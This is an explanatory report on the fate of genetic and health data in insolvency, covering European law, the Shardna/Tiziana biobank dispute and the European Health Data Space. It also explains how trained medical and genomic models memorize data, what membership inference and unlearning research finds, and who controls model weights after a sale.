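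*Do insolvency practitioners have to comply with subject access requests*, by the law firm Gateley, explains that practitioners become controllers when they act for themselves rather than as the company's agent. They do this, for example, when they collect creditors' details to decide on claims. A customer who wants to stop a sale therefore normally has a claim against the insolvent company, which has little to lose from a fine, and later against the buyer.

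The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a code of practice on sharing data that covers mergers and insolvency. Its section on the subject, ICO's *Due diligence when sharing data following mergers and acquisitions*, tells both seller and buyer to:

- establish what data is moving and why the company first collected it;
- identify the legal basis for sharing it;
- decide when and how to inform people, who may have a right to object;
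- document the transfer and get technical advice before sharing data between different systems.

The code warns that an insolvency practitioner may be the controller "for the time being". This conflicts less with the court cases than it seems to, because they leave room for practitioners to be controllers when they make their own decisions about data. The code has no rule for genetic data in insolvency, so a seller has to look to Article 9. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it easier to reuse data for research, including commercial research, and most of its changes to the research rules took effect in February 2026. Reuse remains more restricted where the company first collected the data by consent.

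A Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an enforcement officer could sell databases of personal data to pay a debt without the consent of the people in them. A company had sued a director of an online sales business that owed it money, and the director replied that the business owned two databases of its platform's users, worth more than the debt. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advises the Court of Justice, thought the officer could sell them if the sale was necessary and proportionate to enforce the claim (CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-693/22* (2024)). The officer would then be the controller, according to Allen & Overy's *CJEU publishes AG opinion on sale of a database of personal data*.

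His opinion did not bind the court, and it concerned a shopping platform. A sale of DNA data would also need an Article 9 exception. The exception for legal claims probably would not let a creditor sell people's DNA records to recover a debt unrelated to those people.

When a German hospital becomes insolvent, patients can usually see their files through the administrator while proceedings are open. Once the proceedings end, or if the hospital has too little money for a court to open them, German law does not generally specify who must store the files, delete them or give patients access (DSK's *Besserer Schutz von Patientendaten bei Schließung von Krankenhäusern* (2024)). Outsiders could have accessed the records at some closed hospitals.

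The regulators want every hospital to plan in advance for its files, as North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse already require. North Rhine-Westphalia also provides funds for storage. Some states make doctors' professional bodies responsible for the files of closed practices, but not for those of hospitals. The GDPR does not prevent abandonment any more reliably than section 554 of the US Bankruptcy Code, because its duty to protect the data has little effect if no one is there to carry it out.

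### Shardna's 230,000 samples

Ogliastra is a mountainous part of Sardinia known for its many centenarians. Its villages were isolated for centuries, so residents share much of their ancestry, which makes genes linked to disease easier to find. In Talana, 75% of about 1,200 people descended from eight founding fathers and ten founding mothers.

Shardna, a company with public and private investors, began work there in 2000. It recruited 11,700 people in ten villages to study conditions such as hypertension, migraine and kidney stones. It opened a laboratory and a small clinic, offered free check-ups, and explained the research at public meetings. More than 80% of the people it approached took part (Piciocchi, Ducato and colleagues (2017), in *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks*).

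In 2009 the majority shareholder sold his shares for €3 million to the San Raffaele Foundation, a medical charity. The foundation ran into financial trouble in 2011, and Shardna went bankrupt in 2012. Italian bankruptcy law required the official receiver to sell to the highest bidder in a competitive process and set no conditions on the buyer's plans. The receiver added a condition similar to the American "qualified buyer" standard, requiring the buyer to work mainly in genetic or medical research.

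Tiziana Life Sciences, a British biotechnology company, bought the collection in 2016 for €258,000. The purchase included the samples, medical histories, signed consent forms and equipment. *Le biobanche di popolazione al vaglio della Suprema Corte di Cassazione* (Fanni, 2022) reports more than 230,000 samples from about 11,300 donors. Court papers give 11,700 donors, and news reports gave almost 13,000. Based on the figure in court papers, Tiziana paid about €22 per donor, close to what TTAM paid per 23andMe customer.

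The donors had not agreed to let Tiziana have their data and samples. Hundreds complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that they did not know who controlled their data or how long the samples would be kept, and that they could not withdraw. On October 6, 2016, the Garante temporarily blocked Tiziana from using the collection. The company could still store it, contact donors to ask for new consent, and answer their requests.

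The Garante provisionally considered the planned research compatible with Shardna's, but it was concerned that the donors had not heard about the new controller or had a chance to decide. It also said that Tiziana could apply for exemptions if contacting everyone was impractical.

Tiziana challenged the block instead, and the Cagliari court annulled it in a judgment published on June 6, 2017. The judge thought the privacy code did not cover a change of controller, and saw no need for new consent when donors could still exercise their rights and the buyer was a research company with the same aims. Tiziana's founder, Gabriele Cerrone, called the result "a turning point" (BusinessLIVE's *UK biotech firm a step closer to getting access to Sardinian genetic* (2017)).

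Even so, Tiziana could not use the samples because a court had seized them. Prosecutors were investigating the disappearance of about 25,000 tubes from a village laboratory before the purchase. Tiziana was not a suspect, and the courts eventually cleared the geneticist at the center of the case, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Alleged "theft" of Sardinian DNA*. Meanwhile, some donors withdrew their consent. In December 2017 the Garante ordered Tiziana to record their objections, and by early 2020 about 1,000 people had signed to withdraw.

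Italy's highest court overturned the Cagliari judgment on October 7, 2021. The ruling, Corte di Cassazione's *Civile Ord. Sez. 1 Num. 27325 Anno 2021* (2021), applied the Italian privacy code as it stood before the GDPR. It reasoned as follows:

1. Article 16 of the code allowed a controller that stopped using data to pass it to another controller for a compatible purpose.
2. Such a transfer ended the first controller's use of the data and began a separate use by the new one. The buyer did not simply step into the seller's place.
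3. The buyer therefore had to inform people and get their consent, with especially strict rules for genetic data.
4. It could avoid these duties only through the code's own exceptions, such as research that an ethics committee and the Garante had approved because informing donors was not possible.

The judges noted that Tiziana did not appear to have asked the Garante to waive the notice. They did not cancel the sale, although Article 16 made transfers in breach of its rules legally ineffective. They sent the case back to Cagliari for a different judge to decide.

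The ruling is strong authority for asking donors for consent again, but it is uncertain how much weight it carries under today's law. Italy repealed Article 16 in 2018 when it adapted its code to the GDPR. Fanni accepts that a court might now treat a buyer as continuing the seller's use of the data, though she expects that the duty to inform people will survive and that consent will remain central in Italy. She also thinks the villagers' original consent had no commercial element. This argument is less persuasive, since Shardna was itself a company with private investors and had obtained patents.

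Italy has since made research without consent somewhat easier. A 2024 law dropped the requirement to consult the Garante in advance when researchers cannot obtain consent, though they must still follow the Garante's safeguards (Van Quathem and Somaini, 2024, *Italian Legislator and Regulator Update Rules on Processing of Health Data*). A buyer in Tiziana's position could try this route, but it would struggle to show that it cannot reach thousands of people in ten villages, and it could not override those who have refused.

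Tiziana still holds the rights to the collection. A local foundation has announced a lawsuit in Cagliari over who owns the DNA, and wants it returned to the community after many years of "scientific standstill" (L'Unione Sarda's *DNA of Sardinians of Ogliastra, the Foundation announces the appeal*). The block preserved the donors' right to decide, but the dispute and the seizure also deprived them of the research they had volunteered for.

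Iceland's government made it a condition of deCODE's license that the biobank stay in Iceland even if others became involved, according to *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks*. The condition was in place before deCODE's bankruptcy, so nobody had to negotiate it during the sale. Amgen, however, gave no written guarantee that it would last.

### The European Health Data Space

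The EU is building a system that lets researchers use health data without buying it. The European Health Data Space regulation (2025/327) entered into force on March 26, 2025. Part of it gives patients and doctors better access to medical records across borders. The rest deals with "secondary use", meaning research and other uses beyond a person's own care.

Each EU member state must set up a public health data access body. A drug company that wants to use hospital records applies to this body and explains what it wants them for. If the body grants a permit, the hospital has to supply the data, and the company analyzes it in a secure computing environment that the body controls or supervises. The data is anonymous unless the project needs coded individual records. The company can take away results but no personal data. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by the same length.

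The regulation allows the data to be used for purposes including public health, policymaking, teaching and health-related scientific research. Research explicitly includes developing products and training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems. A company's right to take a trained model out of the secure environment depends on whether the model contains personal data, which European regulators say must be judged case by case. The regulation bans using the data for advertising, for making decisions that harm people, or for offering them worse insurance or credit.

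Secondary use does not require people's consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the opt-out later. An opt-out applies only to permits granted after it. For some important public purposes, member states may let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out.

The regulation applies in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2027 | The regulation applies generally, and member states should have named their access bodies |
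| March 26, 2029 | Secondary use of most kinds of data, including health records and health data from biobanks |
| March 26, 2031 | Secondary use of genetic data, clinical trial data and data from research cohorts |

Member states can add stricter safeguards for genetic data and biobanks, so access may vary considerably. Britain is outside the system.

The duty to share binds whoever holds the data, which can include companies that do health research or make health products. If such a company fails and sells its database, the buyer will normally take on that duty, so researchers will not depend on the buyer's goodwill for access. The opt-out will also survive because the member state has to provide it, which makes it more durable than a withdrawal button on the company's website. But the opt-out only prevents secondary use under the regulation. It does not stop the company from selling the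 data or using it under another legal basis.

If nobody buys the database, the regulation helps much less. Access bodies have to publish a catalog of the datasets in their country, so there should at least be a record that the data exists. But these bodies have no general duty to rescue a failed company's files or pay for its freezers. Companies with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are generally exempt from sharing, and a biobank that has shrunk for years could be one of them.

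The system also weakens the donors' position in one respect. In a case like Shardna's, the donors could refuse to let the buyer take over their data, but a drug company could later apply to use the same collection without asking them. Donors who objected would have to opt out separately.

### Would 23andMe have needed new consent?

Judge Walsh let 23andMe move its data into NewCo without asking customers by finding an unwritten exception for transfers within a corporate family. The GDPR has no such exception for sensitive data. As the lawyers designed the deal, NewCo was a separate legal entity that would run the service and decide how to use the data, so it would probably have been a new controller and needed its own Article 9 exception.

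23andMe could have argued that the same people would do the same work under the same policies, so the original consent carried over. A court in Cagliari reasoned similarly in 2017, but Italy's highest court rejected that reasoning. Depending on national law, a research exception might have covered some studies without new consent, but it would not have covered ancestry reports or the subscription business.

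If 23andMe's own shares had been sold instead, the company would have remained the controller, and the new owner could have relied on customers' existing consent for the existing purposes. The same is probably true of the reserve plan, in which TTAM would have taken over 23andMe itself through the bankruptcy. European law thus has the same gap as the state genetic privacy laws, though the GDPR still governs what the company does with the data after a share sale, and customers can still withdraw their consent.

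These questions had some practical bearing because 23andMe also had customers in Europe. The 2023 breach alone affected 155,600 people in Britain. The British and Canadian regulators wrote to the U.S. Trustee, stressing that their laws still applied to those customers' data, and promised to send their findings on the breach to any buyer, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

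European regulators also have more time to act. In the United States, opponents had about two weeks to stop the 23andMe sale. Long after a deal has closed, a European regulator can still order the buyer to stop using the data or delete it. The buyer may therefore own a database it can't use, as Tiziana did.

A careful buyer will offer less for such a database or insist on buying the company's shares. An insolvency practitioner raising money for creditors also has reason to prefer a share sale, unless the company's debts put buyers off. Shardna went through both kinds of deal. In 2009 its majority shareholder sold his shares for €3 million, which gave the buyer control of the villagers' samples, and no regulator intervened. In 2016 the sale of the samples themselves raised less than a tenth of that and led to the block.

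## What a trained model keeps of the people in its data

About 1.9 million customers deleted their 23andMe accounts before the sale, but this did not change the models the company had already trained on their data. How much a model retains about one person depends on its type, its size and the amount of data used to train it. Some retain almost nothing, but one experimental hospital model reproduced names and dates from the notes it was trained on.

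Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training records. The weights mostly encode general patterns, such as a link between smoking and lung disease. But encoding details of a single record also reduces the errors, and this is called memorization. Models tend to memorize unusual records, because no general pattern covers them.

A model can leak a memorized record to different degrees. In membership inference, someone who already has a person's record works out whether it was in the training data. In attribute inference, someone who knows part of a record uses the model to fill in the rest. In reconstruction, also called extraction, someone recovers a record or a long piece of it from the model.

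*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) pointed out that knowing someone's record was in a model's training data can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the data had the same disease. If a model were trained on all of 23andMe's research participants, knowing that someone was in the data would show only that they were a customer and had agreed to research. The same knowledge would be more sensitive for the institute's model of treatment-resistant depression, because its training data presumably came from people with depression.

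### From DNA mixtures to likelihood ratios

Geneticists had a version of this test before computer scientists did. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) developed a way to tell whether one person's DNA was present in a forensic sample from many people. At each of a very large number of positions, they checked whether the person's DNA was closer to the mixture or to the general population. A single position gives almost no evidence, but by combining the small differences they could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

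The same arithmetic works on published research averages, because a table of how common each variant is among a study's participants also describes a mixture of their DNA. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health restricted public access to such tables for this reason. GSK licensed summary data of this general kind from 23andMe in 2023. The risk falls as the group grows, because one person among a million barely changes an average.

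For AI models, the standard test is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced. It works like this:

1. The tester trains many reference models on similar data, some with the target record and some without it.
2. The tester gives each model the record and notes its confidence p in the correct answer. Converting p to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)) makes the values follow a bell curve more closely.
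3. The tester fits one bell curve to the models that had the record and another to those that did not.
4. The tester gives the record to the real model and compares its φ with the two curves.

The result is a ratio:

Λ = P(φ if the record was in the data) / P(φ if it was not)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the record was in the data. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) explains that, by a statistical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same number can identify more members at the same rate of false alarms. This holds only if the two curves are accurate.

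Suppose that the reference models are typically 73% confident about a woman's X-ray if they were trained without it and 92% confident if they were trained with it. These correspond to φ values of about 1 and 2.5. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the real model is 90% confident, that confidence is about 15 times as likely if her X-ray was in the training data than if it wasn't.

### How far to trust a positive result

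Researchers had been using average accuracy to score tests of whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues objected that a test can be nearly random for most people and still identify a few with near certainty, and those few are the ones at risk. They proposed counting how many people in the training data a test correctly identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of those who aren't in it.

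Even a test that does well on this measure can mislead. Take one that catches 10% of members with 0.1% false alarms, and use it on 100,000 people:

| Share of the people tested who were in the data | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 25 | 400 | 96 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

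A random American tested against a model trained on all 13 million 23andMe customers would be close to the second row. A random person tested against a model trained on a few thousand cancer patients would be far below the last row, so a positive result would mean little. But attackers seldom pick people at random. If an insurer knows that an applicant attended the hospital that supplied the data, that applicant would be much nearer the top of the table. A negative result proves almost nothing in any row, because the test misses 90% of members.

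### What experiments on medical models found

Many experiments use MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 of its patients. Like 23andMe's model of medical histories, it predicts the next event in a patient's record.

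A model can guess a diagnosis correctly without having memorized it, so researchers testing for memorization needed something that medical knowledge could not predict. They trained a second copy of the model on patient histories that each ended with a random label, A or B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this copy scored 0.549 at recovering the labels of patients in its training data and 0.500 for other patients. To check that the test worked, they ran it on a model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, which recovered the labels perfectly.

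Researchers gave the original model the start of a patient's history and let it continue. At its best stage of training, it produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had one, and in 16.8% for similar patients it had never seen. It also produced the diagnosis in 11% of continuations for training patients who had never had it. Someone could therefore learn very little from these outputs about who had depression. The openings were short, however, and longer ones might have revealed more.

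Two other studies of models trained on MIMIC-IV also found little sign of the training data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, on 10,000 questions and answers from its training data and 10,000 others. The basic test scored 0.54 and identified 1.46% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Even if half the candidates were in the training data, a flag from that test would be right only about 59% of the time.

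The other study, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), found no significant membership signal in a model called EHRMamba2. Given only a patient's age, the model did not reveal sensitive diagnoses, but longer excerpts from the record improved its predictions. Some predictions were reasonable inferences, such as HIV from a very low count of one type of immune cell. It was harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The researchers flagged such cases for further checks, since a wrong inference and a memorized fact can look the same in the model's output.

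Memorization was much worse when a very large model learned from a small number of records. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, to suggest diagnoses using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system. They deliberately left names and dates in the records. The training raised the model's accuracy on new patients from 48.6% to 54.8%, but the model also reproduced 3,192 identifying details from the records, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

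When the model was given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a record, about 2% of its outputs matched 30 or more consecutive tokens of the original. With 500 tokens, 28% did. Some of this overlap is standard hospital wording, because 7% of the model's outputs matched even before it had trained on the records. Removing names before training would have helped, but software for finding names missed 30 identifying details in 200 outputs that the researchers checked by hand.

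The number of weights per patient accounts for some of the difference between these studies. Stibbe and colleagues' main model had about 217 weights per patient, while Llama 3 had 800,000 per record. Similarly, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that LiRA worked on language models trained on very large amounts of text, but scored below 0.7 in practical settings.

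### A low average can hide a few exposed patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to each patient separately. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then compared the models trained on a given patient's record with the rest. They used small models, with about 1.5 million weights, and took steps to prevent overtraining.

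The average result was close to guessing, but in every dataset a few patients were highly vulnerable. The Llemr result is less reassuring in this light because it is also an average. Stibbe and colleagues did look for individual cases and found few that their model recovered with high confidence.

Larger models exposed more people. Among skin photographs, nobody scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest of four models. The next two exposed 1 in 10,000 people and 1 in 1,000, and the largest, which was also much better at diagnosis, exposed 1 in 10. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so the researchers counted each photograph as a different person.

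The most exposed records often came from groups that were small in the data. In a set of emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole set. Some patients were still exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

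The researchers also attacked two published chest X-ray models with a test that needed less computation and only one reference model, which they downloaded. The test scored 0.61 and 0.65. Some of that success may come from differences between the hospitals that supplied members and non-members, though a real attacker could use those differences too.

Memorization can also harm a patient without any attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that a model's predictions can shift when it processes later records from people in its training data, even after their health has changed. The model may respond to something about the patient instead of the disease, which could lead to a misdiagnosis. This matters for a company like 23andMe because many of its customers both supply training data and receive predictions.

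### Models that read DNA

Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin (2025), in *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models*, used the data most like that in a consumer database. They trained models to write lists of genetic variants, using chromosome 22 from 2,504 volunteers in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public research collection. A language model with 124 million weights memorized more than one with about 12 million. The results varied considerably between runs, and the researchers concluded that the larger model had overfitted the small dataset.

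Nemecek, Li and colleagues tested four models, with between 12.9 million and 7 billion weights, after further training on only 1,000 short DNA sequences. They planted random sequences of 64 letters in the data, then gave each model the start of a planted sequence and checked whether it recovered the rest. DNABERT-2 recovered about 12% to 15% of the planted sequences, however often each appeared in the data. The smallest model recovered 8% to 12% of those that appeared once and 88% to 100% of those that appeared 20 times. Evo, the largest, recovered all of them when the surrounding DNA was real, even those planted only once. Membership tests, which check whether a given sequence was in the training data, scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on all four models.

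These are high rates, but the real DNA came from bacteria, yeast and a mixed collection of species, and included no individual human genomes. A company that adapts a large model to data from a few hundred people with a rare disease should still worry, because Evo did worst when the dataset was small and the model was large.

In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), Mao, Wang and colleagues tried to extract training data from the model Evo 2 without first planting anything in that data. They gave the model short stretches of DNA and had it generate 30 continuations of each, 5,000 letters long. If at least eight were nearly the same, they treated that group as likely memorized. Of 888 such groups, 85 matched at least 500 letters of the training data.

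DNA from related organisms is often nearly identical, so a match doesn't prove memorization. The researchers kept only clean matches to a single record, which left 22. Four of those passed their strictest check for similar sequences in the material they had used as prompts. All of this was public data from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA found mostly in bacteria.

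A disease-prediction model like 23andMe's PRSformer produces a risk estimate, so it cannot be prompted to continue a stretch of DNA. The more realistic concern is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's data was used in training. Training on millions of people probably keeps the average risk of this low. An ordinary polygenic score built from a very large group should reveal even less, because each weight reflects an average over many people.

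### When the weights change hands

Most of these experiments assume an outsider who can only use the model, but a buyer or licensee may get the weights. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) cites several studies in which access to the weights made it possible to reconstruct whole training records. A buyer that also gets the original data has no need to attack the model. The risk is greater when the weights are transferred without the data, for example to a partner that was never supposed to see individual records.

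Further training by the new owner doesn't reliably remove what the model memorized. Li and colleagues examined a model that had been trained on medical texts and then trained further for another task. In one comparison, 87% of the memorized passages were common to the versions before and after the further training.

A seller could run a quick check before a sale by comparing the model's errors on its training records with its errors on new ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of the two closely tracks LiRA's success. Because the ratio is an average, it could miss a few exposed patients like those Knolle and colleagues found.

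### Taking people out of a finished model

The surest way to remove someone from a model is to retrain it from scratch without their record. This may cost little for a polygenic score and a great deal for a large model. Retraining also requires the rest of the data, so a company that bought only the weights can't do it.

Machine unlearning aims for the same result as retraining a model without a person's record, but with less computation. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a method that prepares for deletions before training. The company divides the data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The models never exchange information, and their predictions are combined into a final one. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model that used her record. It also saves each model at several stages of training, so it can restart from the last version that had not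 yet used her record.

This works well for a few requests. With 20 shards, one deletion affects 5% of the models. Ten random deletions affect about 40% on average:

1 − (19/20)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a company splits its training data at random into 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, ten deletions would affect about eight of the 20 models on average, and a hundred would affect more than 99% of them. The 1.9 million deletions at 23andMe would have come to about 95,000 per shard, so the company would have had to retrain every model. Sharding therefore saves the least retraining in a bankruptcy, when many people want their data deleted at once and the company has little money for computing.

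Sharding, which splits the data among several models, can make them less accurate because each learns from only a fraction of it. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that sharding has little effect on accuracy in simple tasks but needs to be combined with other methods in complex ones. Lower accuracy could be a serious problem in genetics, where researchers need very large groups to find small effects.

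Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on certain records. It usually takes less computation than retraining, but doesn't guarantee the same result. Many methods also need those records, which is a problem if the company has already deleted them.

Unlearning can create a new leak. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that someone who can compare a model before and after unlearning can learn more about the people who stayed in the data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) confirmed this added risk in tests of five unlearning methods on six datasets. After a sale, several versions of the model may well exist, because the seller, the buyer and a research partner could each have kept a copy from a different date.

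Relatives complicate every kind of deletion. Siblings share about half of their DNA on average, so a model may still reflect much of what they have in common after one sibling's data is removed from it. A similar problem exists in text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, though they didn't test genetic data.

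### Differential privacy

The alternative is to train the model so that no single person has much influence on it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set S of possible finished models:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The usual method limits how much each record can change the weights in any training step, then adds random noise.

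The guarantee limits how accurate any membership test can be. Ignoring δ, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most e^ε × 0.1% of members. With ε = 1, that is about 0.27%, far below the 10% caught by the test in the earlier example. If half the people tested were in the data, a flag would be right at most 73% of the time, compared with 99% in that example.

Experiments broadly agree with the theory. In the study of 2,504 volunteers, training with ε = 1 generally made membership tests less successful. Knolle and colleagues also found lower risk with smaller values of ε, but at ε = 1 a few patients were still more exposed than the formula seemed to allow. This happened because the researchers had applied the guarantee to each record, and many patients had several. Genetic companies could make the same mistake by protecting a customer's DNA, surveys and blood tests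 separately, so the guarantee has to cover all of one person's data together.

Nemecek, Li and colleagues cite earlier work on predicting traits from DNA in which differential privacy was effective, but the noise it added made the models measurably less accurate. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing to recent models with strong privacy guarantees and little loss of accuracy. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, a comparison of methods for producing artificial gene-activity data, warns that a model may leak little simply because it has learned little.

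For a company that might fail, the main advantage is that the protection is built into the weights, so a new owner can't remove it without training the model on the same people's data again. But the company has to choose this protection before training, because adding it later requires retraining the model.

Differential privacy also protects individuals much better than groups. If ε is 1 for one person, it is 5 for a family of five in the same database, so the family's combined data could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. A rare variant that the whole family carries could therefore have a much larger effect on the model than any one member's data.

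## Who controls a model after its maker is sold

A company can sell a trained model separately from the data, because the model runs without the records it was trained on. A bankrupt company may therefore find a buyer for its model even when regulators or customers stop it from selling the data.

### Weights as property

Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) explain in an article for bankruptcy lawyers that the assets AI development produces include trained models and their weights. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* counts fine-tuned weights, which a company has adjusted by further training, among a failed AI company's most valuable assets. In bankruptcy, the models and weights become part of the estate.

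Trade secret law usually protects a model's weights best. It covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection is fragile when a company fails, because departing staff may keep copies and the servers may be left unmonitored. Copyright in weights is doubtful, since American law requires a human author and a training program sets the numbers. Some models have no protection. Researchers often publish the weights of polygenic scores, and anyone can then keep using them.

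When a bankrupt company built on someone else's model, it often owns only its own adjustments, Chafetz and colleagues note. It may also be unable to transfer its license for the underlying model. Bankruptcy law generally overrides contract terms that forbid a transfer, but section 365(c) leaves them in force where other law lets the supplier refuse a new customer, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). This is a particular problem for non-exclusive patent and copyright licenses. A buyer could pay for fine-tuned weights and still need the supplier's permission to run them.

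The Bankruptcy Code's privacy test is much less of an obstacle. A disease-prediction model normally contains no names or contact details, so a company could sell it without a privacy ombudsman. This is less clear for the experimental hospital model that reproduced patients' names.

California has partly closed this gap. Since January 2025, its general privacy law has covered personal information inside AI systems that can output it. The law would therefore apply to a model that reproduces patients' records, but probably not to a polygenic score, which only calculates a risk for whoever supplies the DNA.

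### Selling the model and deleting the data

Suppose that a bankrupt testing company has 2 million customers and a model that predicts heart disease from DNA. Several states object to a sale of the customers' records, so the company and the buyer agree on a narrower deal:

1. The buyer pays for the weights, the code and the technical documents.
2. The company deletes the genotype files and surveys, and its laboratory destroys the saliva.
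3. The buyer runs the model on its own patients.

Selling the model and deleting the records protects customers' privacy much better than selling the data, because nobody keeps a file that could lead back to them. But it also makes the model harder to correct, since the buyer can neither retrain it nor quickly check it for memorization without the records. If a former customer asks to be removed from the model, the buyer may not even be able to confirm that her data was used to train it.

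Before it deletes the data, the company could retrain the model without the data of people who have withdrawn, test it for leaks and give the buyer the results. This could avoid some of these problems, and a bankruptcy judge could make it a condition of the sale. But a company running out of money might not be able to afford to retrain a large model.

Many buyers will want the data too, since they need it to improve the model. In 2026 Google bid for years of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines to improve its AI models. Another AI company, Mercor, made a backup bid of $7.5 million, and labor groups filed limited objections over employees' personal information, according to Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that selling data for AI training quickly runs into privacy laws such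 as California's. This gives sellers with sensitive records a reason to offer the finished model instead.

### Two failed health companies

Babylon Health, a British company founded in 2013, offered video appointments and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and advised them whether to see a doctor. In August 2023 its holding company and its AI research division went into administration, an insolvency procedure, according to UKTN (2023). eMed Healthcare UK, the subsidiary of an American company that mainly does medical testing, bought some of their assets.

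*Weighed in the Balances*, in the London Review of Books, describes the core of Babylon's technology as a huge database of facts about diseases, symptoms and risk factors, with their probabilities. This is closer to a medical reference book than to a model trained on patients' histories. If the probabilities came from published research and doctors' estimates, Babylon could sell the database without passing on information about individual patients.

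Babylon had also built GP at Hand, an online service for about 100,000 patients of Britain's National Health Service. UKTN reported that eMed had bought the service, but Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed* and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health UK in administration, assets sold to eMed Healthcare Ltd* reported that the sale excluded it. The second account is probably right, because Telecare Aware used the administrators' own announcement. If so, the patients' records most likely stayed with the medical practice. The administrators also said that services for Babylon's users should continue as normal, which suggests that the private customers' accounts went to eMed with the software.

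The American company Pear Therapeutics made prescription apps for addiction and insomnia. It filed for Chapter 11 in April 2023 with $32 million of debt, two years after its valuation reached $1.6 billion, according to Rychlewski (2023). Four buyers paid a total of $6.05 million for its assets. Nox Health bought the insomnia app for $3.9 million, according to MobiHealthNews' *Pear Therapeutics assets sold for $6M at auction after bankruptcy*. Harvest Bio paid $2.03 million for the addiction apps, the trademarks and Pear's commercial platform. Click Therapeutics paid $70,000 for the patents behind Pear's system for developing apps, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pear pulped*.

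After that auction, a patient who wanted her data deleted would first have had to find out which buyer, if any, had it. Pear's insomnia app delivered a standard form of behavioral therapy, so the software itself probably revealed little about its users. With a model trained on millions of customers' DNA, it would be harder to determine what those customers can still demand.

### Which promises reach the model

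Most promises to customers concern their records. They affect a finished model only if someone has extended them to it.

| Promise or rule | Effect on the data | Effect on a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can delete her account | The company deletes most of her data | Usually none |
| The customer can withdraw from research | The company leaves her out of new studies | None, though a new version should leave her out |
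| The buyer will not share personal information with insurers | The buyer cannot give them her record | It may still be able to license them the model |
| A data license requires the licensee to destroy models at the end | The licensee returns or deletes the data | The licensee must destroy the model too |
| A regulator orders deletion of derived models | The company deletes the data | The company must destroy the model too |

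The insurance promise has the least obvious gap. A life insurer could license a disease model and run it on applicants who supply their DNA. The insurer would learn nothing about the people in the training data, but it would use their data to charge other people more. Customers who wanted to prevent this would need limits on how the buyer uses the model as well as on sharing their records.

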